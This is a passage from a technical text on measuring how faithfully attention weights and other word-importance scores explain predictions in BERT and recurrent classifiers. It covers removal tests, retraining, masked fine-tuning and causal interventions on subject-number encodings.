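| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

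Trained models can therefore make similar predictions with very different attention. Such models are harder to obtain than Jain and Wallace's search suggested, because a given change in attention came with a larger change in output than in their search. On the diabetes task, the adversary also lost accuracy, although a milder one kept an F1 of 0.775 with an attention divergence of 0.409.

On three of the four datasets, the adversary's weights were much less useful to the simple network than the original weights. On both film-review datasets they were worse than equal weights, which gave 0.812 and 0.863. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words. The result shows that the original weights pick out informative words, but not that the LSTM relied on those words, because the vector at one word can contain information from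 any other. The adversary may have moved the evidence about "waste" to the position of "was" and attended to it there.

In that case, its attention weights would correctly show which vectors it used, even though under the model assumption the different weights count as proof of unfaithfulness. Comparing outputs and weights can't show whether this happened, so a low score for attention on the model consistency test is equally ambiguous.

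### Would training on masked words help?

If attention misleads because vectors lose track of their own words, training that preserves this information should help. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tested the idea on the same kind of recurrent classifier. Its output score is

$$S=w\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t+b=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(w\cdot h_t+b),$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at word $t$. The score is thus a weighted average of the scores that each vector would give alone. If four vectors would each give 3, every set of weights gives 3. If one would give 6 and the others 0, a weight of 0.5 on that one also gives 3, but moving the weight elsewhere changes the result.

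The ordinary classifiers were closer to the first case. On a news dataset, putting all the attention on a single word gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89. The choice of word made little difference because information about the class had spread to nearly all the vectors.

Tutek and Šnajder added BERT's training task, in which the network also had to predict randomly hidden words. On the news dataset, the average fell to 0.70. Shuffling the attention weights then usually did more damage, as these drops in F1 (in percentage points) show:

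| Dataset | Additive attention, ordinary | Additive, with hidden words | Dot-product attention, ordinary | Dot-product, with hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 5.0 | 15.6 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| News | 3.9 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Newsgroups | 14.1 | 66.0 | 36.8 | 72.8 |
| Full film reviews | 13.4 | 26.5 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Anaemia | 22.4 | 37.7 | 14.4 | 33.9 |

Trained adversaries also had to differ more from the original predictions to reach the same difference in attention, apart from one outlier for diabetes. Alternatives became harder to find, but accuracy fell by up to about three points. Tutek and Šnajder draw few conclusions from the adversaries, partly because a model trained to repeat another model's mistakes may have to rely on similar words anyway.

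Several details count against trusting BERT's attention just because BERT learned by filling in blanks. Both exceptions in the table occur with dot-product attention, the type BERT uses. With more LSTM layers, the benefit of the extra task became erratic, and BERT has 12 layers. A fine-tuned classifier no longer trains on hidden words and may lose what that training preserved. The [MASK] position is also a special case, because its vector has no visible word to stay close to and must get its information from the context.

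The negative results don't transfer directly to BERT either. The recurrent classifiers have one set of attention weights between the word vectors and the output, so Jain and Wallace could change those weights while holding everything else fixed. In BERT, changing the weights in layer 3 changes the queries, keys and values of every later layer. Shuffling the weights in all 144 heads would probably ruin the prediction, while shuffling them in one head might have no effect because the other heads and the residual connection compensate. Neither outcome would be good evidence about whether the weights are faithful.

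The closest equivalent is BERT's last layer, where the attention weights from [MASK] can be changed without changing the vectors they apply to. A search for alternative weights might well succeed there, since probes can already recover much of the information about number from the vector at [MASK] by that point. That would be a good reason not to explain "do" by last-layer attention, but attention in earlier layers, where "pictures" first influences [MASK], could still be faithful.

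## Faithfulness as the effect of removing words

Removal tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, whereas consistency tests compare explanations with one another. The tester hides the words that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If BERT prefers "do" to "does" in "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne" because of "pictures", hiding that word should weaken the preference, while hiding "of" should have little effect. Nobody has to decide in advance which words ought to matter, and the test needs only a ranking, which attention can supply.

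### Measures of removal

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the text $x$, measured on the same quantity that the explanation concerns, such as $S_{\text{do}}-S_{\text{does}}$. The simplest measure blanks out one word at a time:

$$\delta_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ hidden. A tester can correlate these drops with the word scores, as in the blank-out results for BERT's attention above. The drops can also serve as an explanation in their own right, under the name leave-one-out.

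Comprehensiveness and sufficiency work with groups of words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, average over the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. With $R_k$ as the top $k$% and $K$ as the set of percentages,

$$\text{comp}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big[f(x)-f(x\setminus R_k)\big],\qquad \text{suff}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big[f(x)-f(R_k)\big].$$

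A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing its top words weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words nearly preserves it. The percentages suit long texts. In a sentence with seven eligible words, 5% and 10% are less than one word, so counting words makes more sense there.

For the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the tester hides words one after another, from the top of the ranking down, and averages the drops:

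$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus 1..k})\big],$$

followed by an average over all texts. Fidelity uses the same procedure but stops when the predicted class changes. If text $j$ has $N_j$ words and changes class after $C_j$ removals, the fidelity over $n$ texts is

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{C_j}{N_j}.$$

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show what can happen along the way. They ranked the words in part of a positive film review by Integrated Gradients and hid them in that order:

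| Words hidden | Text | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| 1 | The ___ images and solemn words | 97.6% |
| 2 | The ___ ___ and solemn words | 96.4% |
| 3 | The ___ ___ and ___ words | 71.7% |
| 4 | ___ ___ and ___ words | 86.0% |
| 5 | ___ ___ ___ ___ words | 94.8% |

Hiding "beautiful" lowers the probability of the predicted class by 1.5 percentage points. Hiding the top three words lowers it by 27.4 points, but hiding the top five lowers it by only 4.3. Over five removals, AOPC is 49.0/6, or about 8.2 points. The predicted class never changes, so the text contributes nothing to fidelity. A ranking that most readers would accept can therefore look fairly good or worthless, depending on the measure and on how many words the tester hides.

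### Setting attention weights to zero

With attention, a tester can leave the words in the text and change only the weights. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen weights to zero in trained text classifiers and rescaled the others to sum to 1. They did this at the last attention layer, just before the output, so the test checks only whether a large weight marks a vector that matters to the layer above, regardless of what information the vector carries from other words.

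They first removed the single highest weight, which usually changed the output more than removing a random weight did. But in networks with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, the predicted class stayed the same in 86% to 91% of test cases, depending on the dataset. One reason may be that documents contain redundant information. For example, several sentences in a question about sport can reveal the topic.

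Next, Serrano and Smith ranked the attention weights by size and removed them from the highest down until the predicted class changed, then did the same with other rankings. One of these used the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between positions, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in over half of the test cases. In all 16, the cases where it needed fewer outnumbered the cases where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1.

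The gradient has an advantage in this test because it estimates the effect of changing the same weights that the test changes. The result still counts against attention, because any smaller set that changes the decision, however it was found, shows that the attention ranking did not find the smallest one. This standard is strict, though, and a ranking could fail it and still be useful.

In models without an encoder, where each weight applies to a single word, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, and multiplying the two often did better still. Attention's weaker results with an encoder therefore seem to come partly from the mixing of words before the attention layer, and BERT's last layer comes after 11 layers of mixing. But Serrano and Smith tested no transformers, and they warn that models with many heads or several attention layers may behave differently.

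They also think a change of decision is too coarse a signal for language modelling, where almost anything might change the top word. For example, BERT could switch from "do" to "did" without any change in grammatical number. Restricting the choice to target and foil solves this, because the decision then changes only when $S_{\text{do}}-S_{\text{does}}$ changes sign.

### The sign of a word's effect

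The measures so far mostly reward large effects. Liu and colleagues ask whether an explanation also gets the direction right. They take the word $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and record the change in confidence $\Delta C=f(x)-f(x\setminus x^*)$. With $w(x^*)$ as the word's score, the explanation commits a violation if

$$w(x^*)\cdot\Delta C<0.$$

Removing a word with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. If "Martha" gets the most attention when BERT predicts "do", the explanation fails this test, because removing "Martha" should raise the preference for "do". Attention weights are never negative, so attention can pass only when the word with the most weight supports the prediction, as "pictures" does. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a customer praises "good service" but complains of "horrible garbage", and raw attention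 marks both phrases as support for the prediction "negative".

They averaged over three kinds of removal: deleting the word, setting its attention to zero and putting a mask token in its place. These are the shares of explanations with a violation:

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
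| Attention × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

If removing the top word moved the output at random, the violation rate would be about 0.5. Raw attention does only slightly better. The scores in the third row can't be negative either, yet their violation rates are far lower, so the missing sign is only part of the problem. Raw attention also tends to rank the wrong word first.

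Sufficiency and comprehensiveness hardly detected these failures, since explanations with and without violations had similar scores. The study tested recurrent and convolutional networks on text, and transformers only on questions about images. Violations became more common for almost every method as Liu and colleagues added layers, so they may also be common in a 12-layer BERT.

### Inputs the model has never seen

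In the film review, confidence fell to 71.7% and then recovered to 94.8% as more words were removed. The last two words removed were "The" and "and", neither of which is evidence against a good review. The recovery presumably comes from how the classifier responds to a row of blanks. Such an input is out-of-distribution because nothing like it appeared in training, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model processed the original sentence. Deleting the words outright didn't prevent the recovery. Confidence fell to 88.0% and ended at 94.6%, when only the word "words" was left.

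Crothers and colleagues measured how much this matters with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four datasets, using 200 texts for each pair of model and dataset. F1 measures how well a classifier performs. The last two rows show the share of texts whose predicted class never changed, however many words the researchers hid.

| | Film reviews | Toxic comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
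| F1, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity, BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Never changed, BERT | 35.0% | 9.0% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| Never changed, RoBERTa | 35.5% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 14.0% |

On toxic comments, the two models were almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice RoBERTa's. An earlier study took a gap like this as a sign that RoBERTa is harder to interpret. The last two rows suggest that RoBERTa may instead score lower because it keeps its answer when words are removed. It did so for 86% of the comments, and each of those counts as a complete failure of the explanation. Yet keeping the answer is arguably the right behaviour, since about 91% of the validation comments are harmless and removing words from a harmless comment hardly ever makes it toxic.

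Dividing each fidelity by the share of comments that changed class reverses the ranking, giving 0.84 for RoBERTa and 0.33 for BERT. In those comments, RoBERTa's prediction changed after about 16% of the tokens were removed, and BERT's changed after about 67%.

Agreement sentences have a similar asymmetry. If BERT defaults to the singular when it lacks evidence, hiding "picture" will never change its prediction from "does" to "do", even if BERT had used the noun. Correct explanations of singular verbs would then get low fidelity scores. The size of the change in $S_{\text{does}}-S_{\text{do}}$ is a better measure.

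Crothers and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors before and after hiding words. For short film reviews, hiding two important tokens was enough to move the vectors far from those of ordinary reviews. For comments averaging 97 tokens, hiding a couple had little effect, and many more had to be hidden before the class changed. Removal tests can therefore compare explanation methods on one model but shouldn't be used to compare models. A tester could compare attention with gradients on BERT, but not BERT's result with the result for Ding and Koehn's Transformer. The film review shows that caution is needed even on one model, because the results after the third removal reflect the classifier's odd behaviour more than the quality of the ranking.

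Crothers and colleagues speak of masking, but they replaced words with [UNK], the token for words outside the vocabulary, instead of [MASK]. This limits what the study shows about masked models. BERT learns to handle [MASK] during training. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes and can encode any text, so [UNK] should almost never have appeared in its training. That may account for some of the gap between the two models.

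### Retraining after every removal

One remedy is to train the model on inputs that already have gaps. In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", the tester hides the top-ranked words throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what remains and measures how much performance drops. Computer vision researchers introduced the procedure, using grey pixels as the gaps. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text by replacing words with [MASK] and compared each ranking with random masking.

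Plain ROAR can misjudge a faithful explanation when a text contains redundant clues. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful explanation may highlight only "great". After that word is hidden, the new model can still learn the right answer from "liked", so performance stays high and the explanation looks useless. The recursive version computes the explanation again after every round of training, so "liked" should now rank highest and be removed in the next round. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable clues among 16 features, the recursive version removed them in the ideal order, while plain ROAR did not.

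Madsen and colleagues hid a further 10% of the tokens each time and summarised the result as a relative area between curves (RACU). Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens hidden at step $i$, $p_i$ the performance under the explanation's ranking, $b_i$ the performance under random masking, and $b_I$ the performance with everything hidden. Then

$$\text{RACU}=\frac{\sum_i (r_{i+1}-r_i)\,\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i (r_{i+1}-r_i)\,\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}.$$

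The score is 0 for a ranking no better than random. It approaches 100% if hiding the first few words does as much damage as hiding the whole text. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient length | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient length | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
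| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Full film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Story questions, set 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| Story questions, set 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| Story questions, set 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

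On five of the eight datasets, attention scored highest of the four methods tested, although some of the margins are well within the uncertainty. Attention did much better here than in Jain and Wallace's experiments on the same kind of recurrent classifier. No method was best in every test, and Integrated Gradients was worse than random on sentence pairs with the LSTM but the best method with RoBERTa.

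Madsen and colleagues left attention out of the RoBERTa columns. They explain that there is no single way to turn a transformer's attention heads into word scores, and they considered how to do so a research topic of its own.

Every point on the curve comes from a newly trained model, so a high score for attention shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task, but not that the original model used them. Madsen and colleagues accept that the test evaluates an architecture rather than any particular trained model.

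Retraining can also leak the answer, because the explanations concern the correct label. The word "bad" disappears from negative reviews but stays in positive ones, where it didn't count as support, so a new model can learn that "bad" means a positive review. Agreement sentences would make this worse. If a perfect explanation hid the cue in both "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne" and "The picture of the girls [MASK] not disgust Anne", the nouns left before the verb would be "Martha" for "do" and "girls" for "does". A retrained model could get every item right by choosing the verb that disagrees in number with the remaining noun, so the perfect explanation would seem to have removed nothing of value.

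### What masked models already know about gaps

Masked language models seem better suited than other models to inputs with missing words, because they learned to fill in gaps. But BERT's training replaces only about 12% of the tokens with [MASK] (80% of the 15% it selects), while a removal curve runs from 0% to 100% of the tokens removed.

The number of hidden words therefore matters a lot. "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne." has nine tokens apart from [CLS] and [SEP]. If training hid each token independently with a probability of 0.12, nine tokens would contain at least two masks about 30% of the time, but five or more only about 0.2% of the time. Hiding one extra word while BERT predicts the verb thus gives it fairly ordinary input, but hiding half the sentence does not. Sufficiency is the measure most at risk because it hides nearly everything. UltraBERT should tolerate more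 hidden words, since its training hides half of the tokens in some sequences.

Masking is a bigger problem for fine-tuned classifiers. Fine-tuning usually includes no masks, so a model may lose its ability to handle [MASK] tokens. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) found evidence of this. When the whole input was masked, RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class. A model that treated masks as missing information should have at least matched that rule.

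### Fine-tuning with masks

They solve this by masking tokens in the fine-tuning data. Half of each training batch stays intact so that the model still learns the ordinary task. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They also use both intact and masked texts to choose the best version of the model.

This did not lower average accuracy over 16 datasets, which included sentiment, sentence pairs, medical records and question answering. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed on two artificial question-answering sets. With the entire input masked, the models now did at least as well as guessing the most common class.

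The second step checks whether the masked texts are in-distribution for the model. For every internal dimension in every layer, Madsen and colleagues record the largest value over the tokens of each randomly masked validation text. Each masked test text then gets a p-value for each dimension, based on how extreme its own largest value is compared with the validation values. They combine these p-values over dimensions, layers and texts with standard formulas. A small combined p-value means that the masked texts are out-of-distribution.

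They repeat the check for every explanation method because the top-ranked words are not a random selection. Masked texts passed consistently only after fine-tuning with masks. On one dataset with few training examples, masked texts also passed after ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the training was too short for the model to lose its ability to handle [MASK].

Madsen and colleagues stress that passing the test can't prove that an input is in-distribution. Passing also doesn't show that the model uses the same clues as in the full sentence. A model trained on sentences with missing words may have learned to rely on "these" when "pictures" is missing, and its internal values would look normal even if it ignored "these" in the full sentence.

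The third step is the removal test. The tester ranks the words, masks the top 10%, ranks the remaining words again, masks another 10%, and so on until nothing is left. Ranking the words again deals with repeated clues, as in recursive ROAR, but this test uses the same model throughout. The model is never retrained on the masked text, so it can't learn from a leak, and the result applies to the model people will use.

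Madsen and colleagues tested nine measures. The table gives RACU for the smaller RoBERTa on two datasets, next to the scores from recursive ROAR where those exist:

| Measure | Film-review sentences | Film reviews, recursive ROAR | Story questions, set 2 | Story questions, recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (root of summed squares) | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient length (summed absolute values) | 40.3 | – | 96.3 | – |
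| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | – | 65.7 | – |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Scores can exceed 100% because, with a signed ranking, it is possible to hide only the words that support the correct answer. The remaining words then push the model towards a wrong answer, so it does worse than it would with no information.

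Signed gradient times input (Ding and Koehn's vanilla gradient) did worse than random masking on film-review sentences but did well on the story questions. Signed Integrated Gradients did far better on both datasets, so a sign helps only if it is usually right.

Methods that work by masking rank highest, which is partly to be expected because the test also works by masking. Beam search fits the test most closely, since it searches directly for the order of removal that does the most damage according to the test. Madsen and colleagues regard this as an advantage because, if the test is sound, optimising for it produces better explanations. Someone who doubts the test would see the result as circular.

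None of the nine measures uses attention, so the study can't show how faithful BERT's or RoBERTa's attention is. The procedure could also test attention scores if the tester decides beforehand how to convert the heads' attention into word scores and repeats the conversion after each round of masking. To test predictions at [MASK], one could fine-tune BERT to choose between target and foil while hiding a random share of the other words. The results would then apply to the fine-tuned BERT rather than the one Google released.

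### Letting BERT fill the gap

A masked model can also repair the text that the tester has damaged. Input marginalization hides a word, asks BERT which words could stand there, and averages the model's output over those candidates:

$$p(y\mid x_{\setminus i})=\sum_v p_{\text{BERT}}(v\mid x_{\setminus i})\;p(y\mid x_{\setminus i},v).$$

The importance of word $i$ is the difference between the original output and this average over candidate replacements. The model under study receives only complete sentences with one word changed. For "The ___ of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the candidates might include "pictures", "picture" and "thought", so the average would cover both singular and plural subjects.

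This method may understate a word's importance when BERT can predict the word from its context. Suppose that a model chooses the verb from the noun alone and ignores "these" in "These pictures [MASK] ugly". It gives "are" a probability of 0.98 after a plural noun, 0.05 after a singular noun and 0.5 when the noun is masked. Masking "pictures" therefore lowers the probability by 0.48. But BERT uses "these" to predict the noun and proposes a plural 99% of the time, so the average probability over its replacements is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.97. "Pictures" gets a score of only 0.01, although the model relied on it completely.

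The score therefore measures what a word adds to its context rather than what the model used. This is an especially bad problem for agreement because English often marks number more than once. The method works better for an isolated cue, but it needs a run of the model for every candidate. Hiding several words at once also requires joint guesses, which BERT doesn't provide. Ju and colleagues' experiments suggest that a removal test that fills gaps this way would also tend to favour explanations that do the same.

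### Removals that belong to the training

By 2026, practice with gaps had become part of a definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, require two things of an explanation. The first is agreement: the scores must predict how the output changes when somebody intervenes on the model. With $\Delta$ as the observed change, $\hat\Delta$ as the change that the scores imply, and $\xi$ as a tolerance,

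$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi.$$

The second condition is validity, which requires that the model's training covered the intervention. Zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks generally fail it in ordinary models.

Agreement between scores and the effects of removing words is always measured on a particular set of removals. Leave-one-out scores perfectly predict the effect of removing any single word, because they are computed by removing each word in turn. They can still fail to predict the effect of removing a pair such as "these" and "pictures", where either word alone is enough to mark the plural.

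Attention weights have a more basic problem, because a weight of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any particular change in the output. One would first have to fit the weights to the effects of removals, as AT2 does.

Madsen and colleagues built the validity condition into Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Training hides each token with probability $t$, where $t$ ranges from 0 to 1, so the training data ranges from intact to fully masked text. The model therefore learns to treat [MASK] as a sign of missing information, and a word's importance is the change in the output when [MASK] replaces it. This extends the 2024 fine-tuning method to pre-training. Unlike BERT, Steerling processes text in blocks and can't use later blocks.

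[MASK] could also replace the zero vector as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, so that the path would run from a text with every eligible word masked to the full text. Steerling was trained on inputs like those at both ends of this path, but BERT was not trained on fully masked text. In both models, the points in between blend a word's embedding with that of [MASK], which never happens in training, so this baseline would improve the method without fully meeting the validity condition.

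Left-to-right models have no [MASK] token. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, test explanations of Llama and Mistral by randomly setting word embeddings to zero. A word with score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ in the sufficiency test and loses it with that probability in the comprehensiveness test. They measure how much the next-token distribution changes, relative to its change when every embedding is zero.

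They noticed that earlier tests of this type rewarded methods for high average scores. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and raw attention kept 17, so random scores came out ahead on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.052). Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the same for every method. For example, the scores 0.04 and 0.09 have an average of 0.065. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ they become 0.2 and 0.3, with an average of 0.25. The order stays the same. BERT's attention would need a correction like this, because [SEP] often takes most of the weight and leaves every word with a low score.

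After the correction, raw attention from the last layer beat random scores on sufficiency in both models, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 in one and 0.461 against 0.365 in the other. On comprehensiveness it scored about the same as random (0.768 against 0.779, and 0.507 against 0.499). Value Zeroing, which matched the cues best in BERT, had almost the same averages as raw attention.

It is hard to tell how much of this reflects the explanations and how much reflects the zeroed embeddings. Ordinary language model training doesn't include zeroed embeddings, so the test fails the validity condition, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one model's comprehensiveness scores ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4 across methods. A score above 1 means that zeroing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing all of them,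 which looks like a symptom of this problem.

For a masked language model, the same test could use [MASK] in place of the zeros. Setting $\pi$ to about 0.12 in the comprehensiveness test would replace roughly the same share of words with [MASK] as BERT's training does. Higher values would require a model trained with a larger share of words masked.

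## Comparison with causes established by intervention

Plausibility, consistency and removal tests all rely on stand-ins for BERT's reasoning: the rules of grammar, a similar sentence, a smaller model or a damaged text. A tester can get closer to that reasoning by changing BERT's internal vectors while it processes an intact sentence and checking whether the predicted verb changes, or by training a model on data in which a known word decides the answer. In both cases, the tester knows a cause because they controlled it. This standard is stronger, but the first method depends on the altered vector differing only in the intended respect, and the second depends on the trained model using the planted word.

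### Reversing the number of a subject

In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) looked for the part of BERT's vectors that encodes whether a subject is singular or plural. BERT had to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy". For each layer, they collected 4,000 vectors from subject positions and trained a linear probe to separate singular from plural. The probe's weights give one direction in BERT's 768-dimensional space. They erased the information along that direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this to get up to eight directions.

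If $b_j$ is the $j$-th direction, with length 1, and $\lambda_j=h\cdot b_j$ is how far a vector $h$ extends along it, the edited vector is

$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j b_j.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the edit erases grammatical number, so BERT's accuracy should be about 50%, the level expected from guessing. With $\alpha=2$, the edit moves the vector to the mirror-image point, so BERT should treat a singular subject as plural. Accuracy well below 50% therefore shows that BERT used the opposite number encoded in the edited vectors, while a fall to 50% could mean only that the edit destroyed information.

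BERT chose the correct verb form 91.7% of the time before the edit. This fell to 15.4% when Hao and Linzen edited the vectors at every position in layer 8, but only to 57.5% when they edited just the subject's vector. These figures are for the strongest setting they tried ($\alpha=5$ and $k=8$); other settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects. The sentences come from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), where altering BERT's information about relative clauses changed accuracy by at most 35 percentage points.

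To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted those words just as well after the edit, whereas edits along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity by 53 on average. The directions used in the edit therefore seem to carry little besides grammatical number, although this check doesn't cover what else the edit changes in nouns and verbs.

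### When a second word gives the number away

In "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy", only "author" shows that the verb should be "is". For such sentences, editing the subject's vector alone in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero, so the information that determines the verb must still be at the subject's position in those layers and reach [MASK] later. Testers can check attention against this result. A layer-by-layer score that showed the subject's number reaching [MASK] in layer 2 would be wrong for these sentences.

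In "The author that admires the teachers [MASK] happy", the subject and the embedded verb "admires" are both singular. Editing the subject's vector had no effect here, and neither did editing both words' vectors together. Hao and Linzen conclude that a second cue to the subject's number makes BERT spread information about that number across additional positions.

Alternatively, the edit may have missed some of the information, because the probes learned their directions from subjects and a verb may encode number differently. This happened in layers 10 to 12, where no edit worked until the probes learned from the masked verb's position. Editing that position then brought accuracy in layer 12 down to 7.6%. The evidence for spreading is strongest in layer 8, where directions learned from subjects reversed the number of most verbs once the edit covered all positions.

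As in the example "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]", a test that counts only the subject as correct would reject an explanation that ranks "admires" first, even if BERT relied on that word. Ding and Koehn's rule would compare only the scores of "author" and "teachers", which may both be small.

The spreading is also a reason to trace attention back to the input words. If the position of "that" holds the number by layer 8, a head that attends from [MASK] to "that" may be collecting the right information.

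### How clean the edit is

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested such edits on BERT with Wikipedia sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". They edited the vector at [MASK] and used separately trained probes to read two things from it: the number of the subject ("boy") and the number of the noun before the blank ("keys"). If an edit should make the subject plural, its completeness is the probability that the first probe then gives to "plural". Selectivity is 1 if the second probe's answer stays the same, and lower the more it changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. These are results for the last layer:

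| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, reverses the number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Non-linear, reverses the number (best of three) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Linear, erases the number (better of two) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The edit in the first row is a close relative of Hao and Linzen's. Its selectivity of 0.72 means that reversing "boy" also disturbs what the vector encodes about "keys", so part of the effect on the verb could come through the attractor. In layers 1 to 9, the non-linear edits were more reliable than the linear one, and no method was reliable in every layer. (*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same checks to large language models.)

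Canby and colleagues suspect that erasing grammatical number works badly because the result doesn't correspond to any sentence. "The boy" has a plural version, for example, but no version without number. A tester who wants a reference for word scores should therefore reverse the number instead of erasing it.

### Patching value vectors in biographies

Patching takes a vector from a second sentence, so it needs no learned direction. Amirzadeh and colleagues used it on biographies with two to six gender cues, with 287 test texts for each number of cues. They wrote a second version of each text with every cue switched to the opposite gender, changing "Ron Masak" to "Amy Willinsky", "actor" to "actress" and "He" to "She". The replacement names split into the same number of tokens as the originals, so the positions in the two texts match.

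They ran the model on the second version and stored its value vectors. Then they ran it on the original text, but replaced the value vector of one token $j$ in one layer with the stored one. If $p_t$ is the normal probability of the correct pronoun and $p_t^{\neg j}$ the probability after the replacement, the value patching score is

$$p_t-p_t^{\neg j}.$$

They patched value vectors because attention weights depend only on queries and keys. If $v'_j$ is the borrowed vector and $m$ the position of [MASK], a head's output changes from $z_m$ to

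$$z_m+\alpha_{m,j}\,(v'_j-v_j).$$

The weight $\alpha_{m,j}$ stays the same, as it does in Value Zeroing, so the patch changes only the value that the weight multiplies. If a token's value is the same in both texts, the patch has no effect, however large the weight. The patch keeps the attention pattern constant only in its own layer, because later layers compute their queries and keys from the changed vectors.

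Value Zeroing measures how much a cue affects the vector at [MASK], and value patching measures how much it affects the predicted pronoun. Both showed that BERT relied mostly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. The one exception was GPT-2 with only two cues, a first name and a last name, where patching the first name had more effect, presumably because a last name indicates little about gender. When Amirzadeh and colleagues removed the last names and replaced the first names with "he" or "she", BERT's Value Zeroing scores were still higher for the first cue, so the pattern is not specific to names.

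Raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern. For BERT, attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vectors agreed with Value Zeroing.

These results are averages over texts where the model was right, taken separately for the first cue, the second cue and so on, so they don't show how often Value Zeroing finds the most influential cue in a single text. The second version also changes all the cues at once, so in later layers the vector borrowed for "actress" may carry gender information from "Amy" as well.

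### The choice of patch

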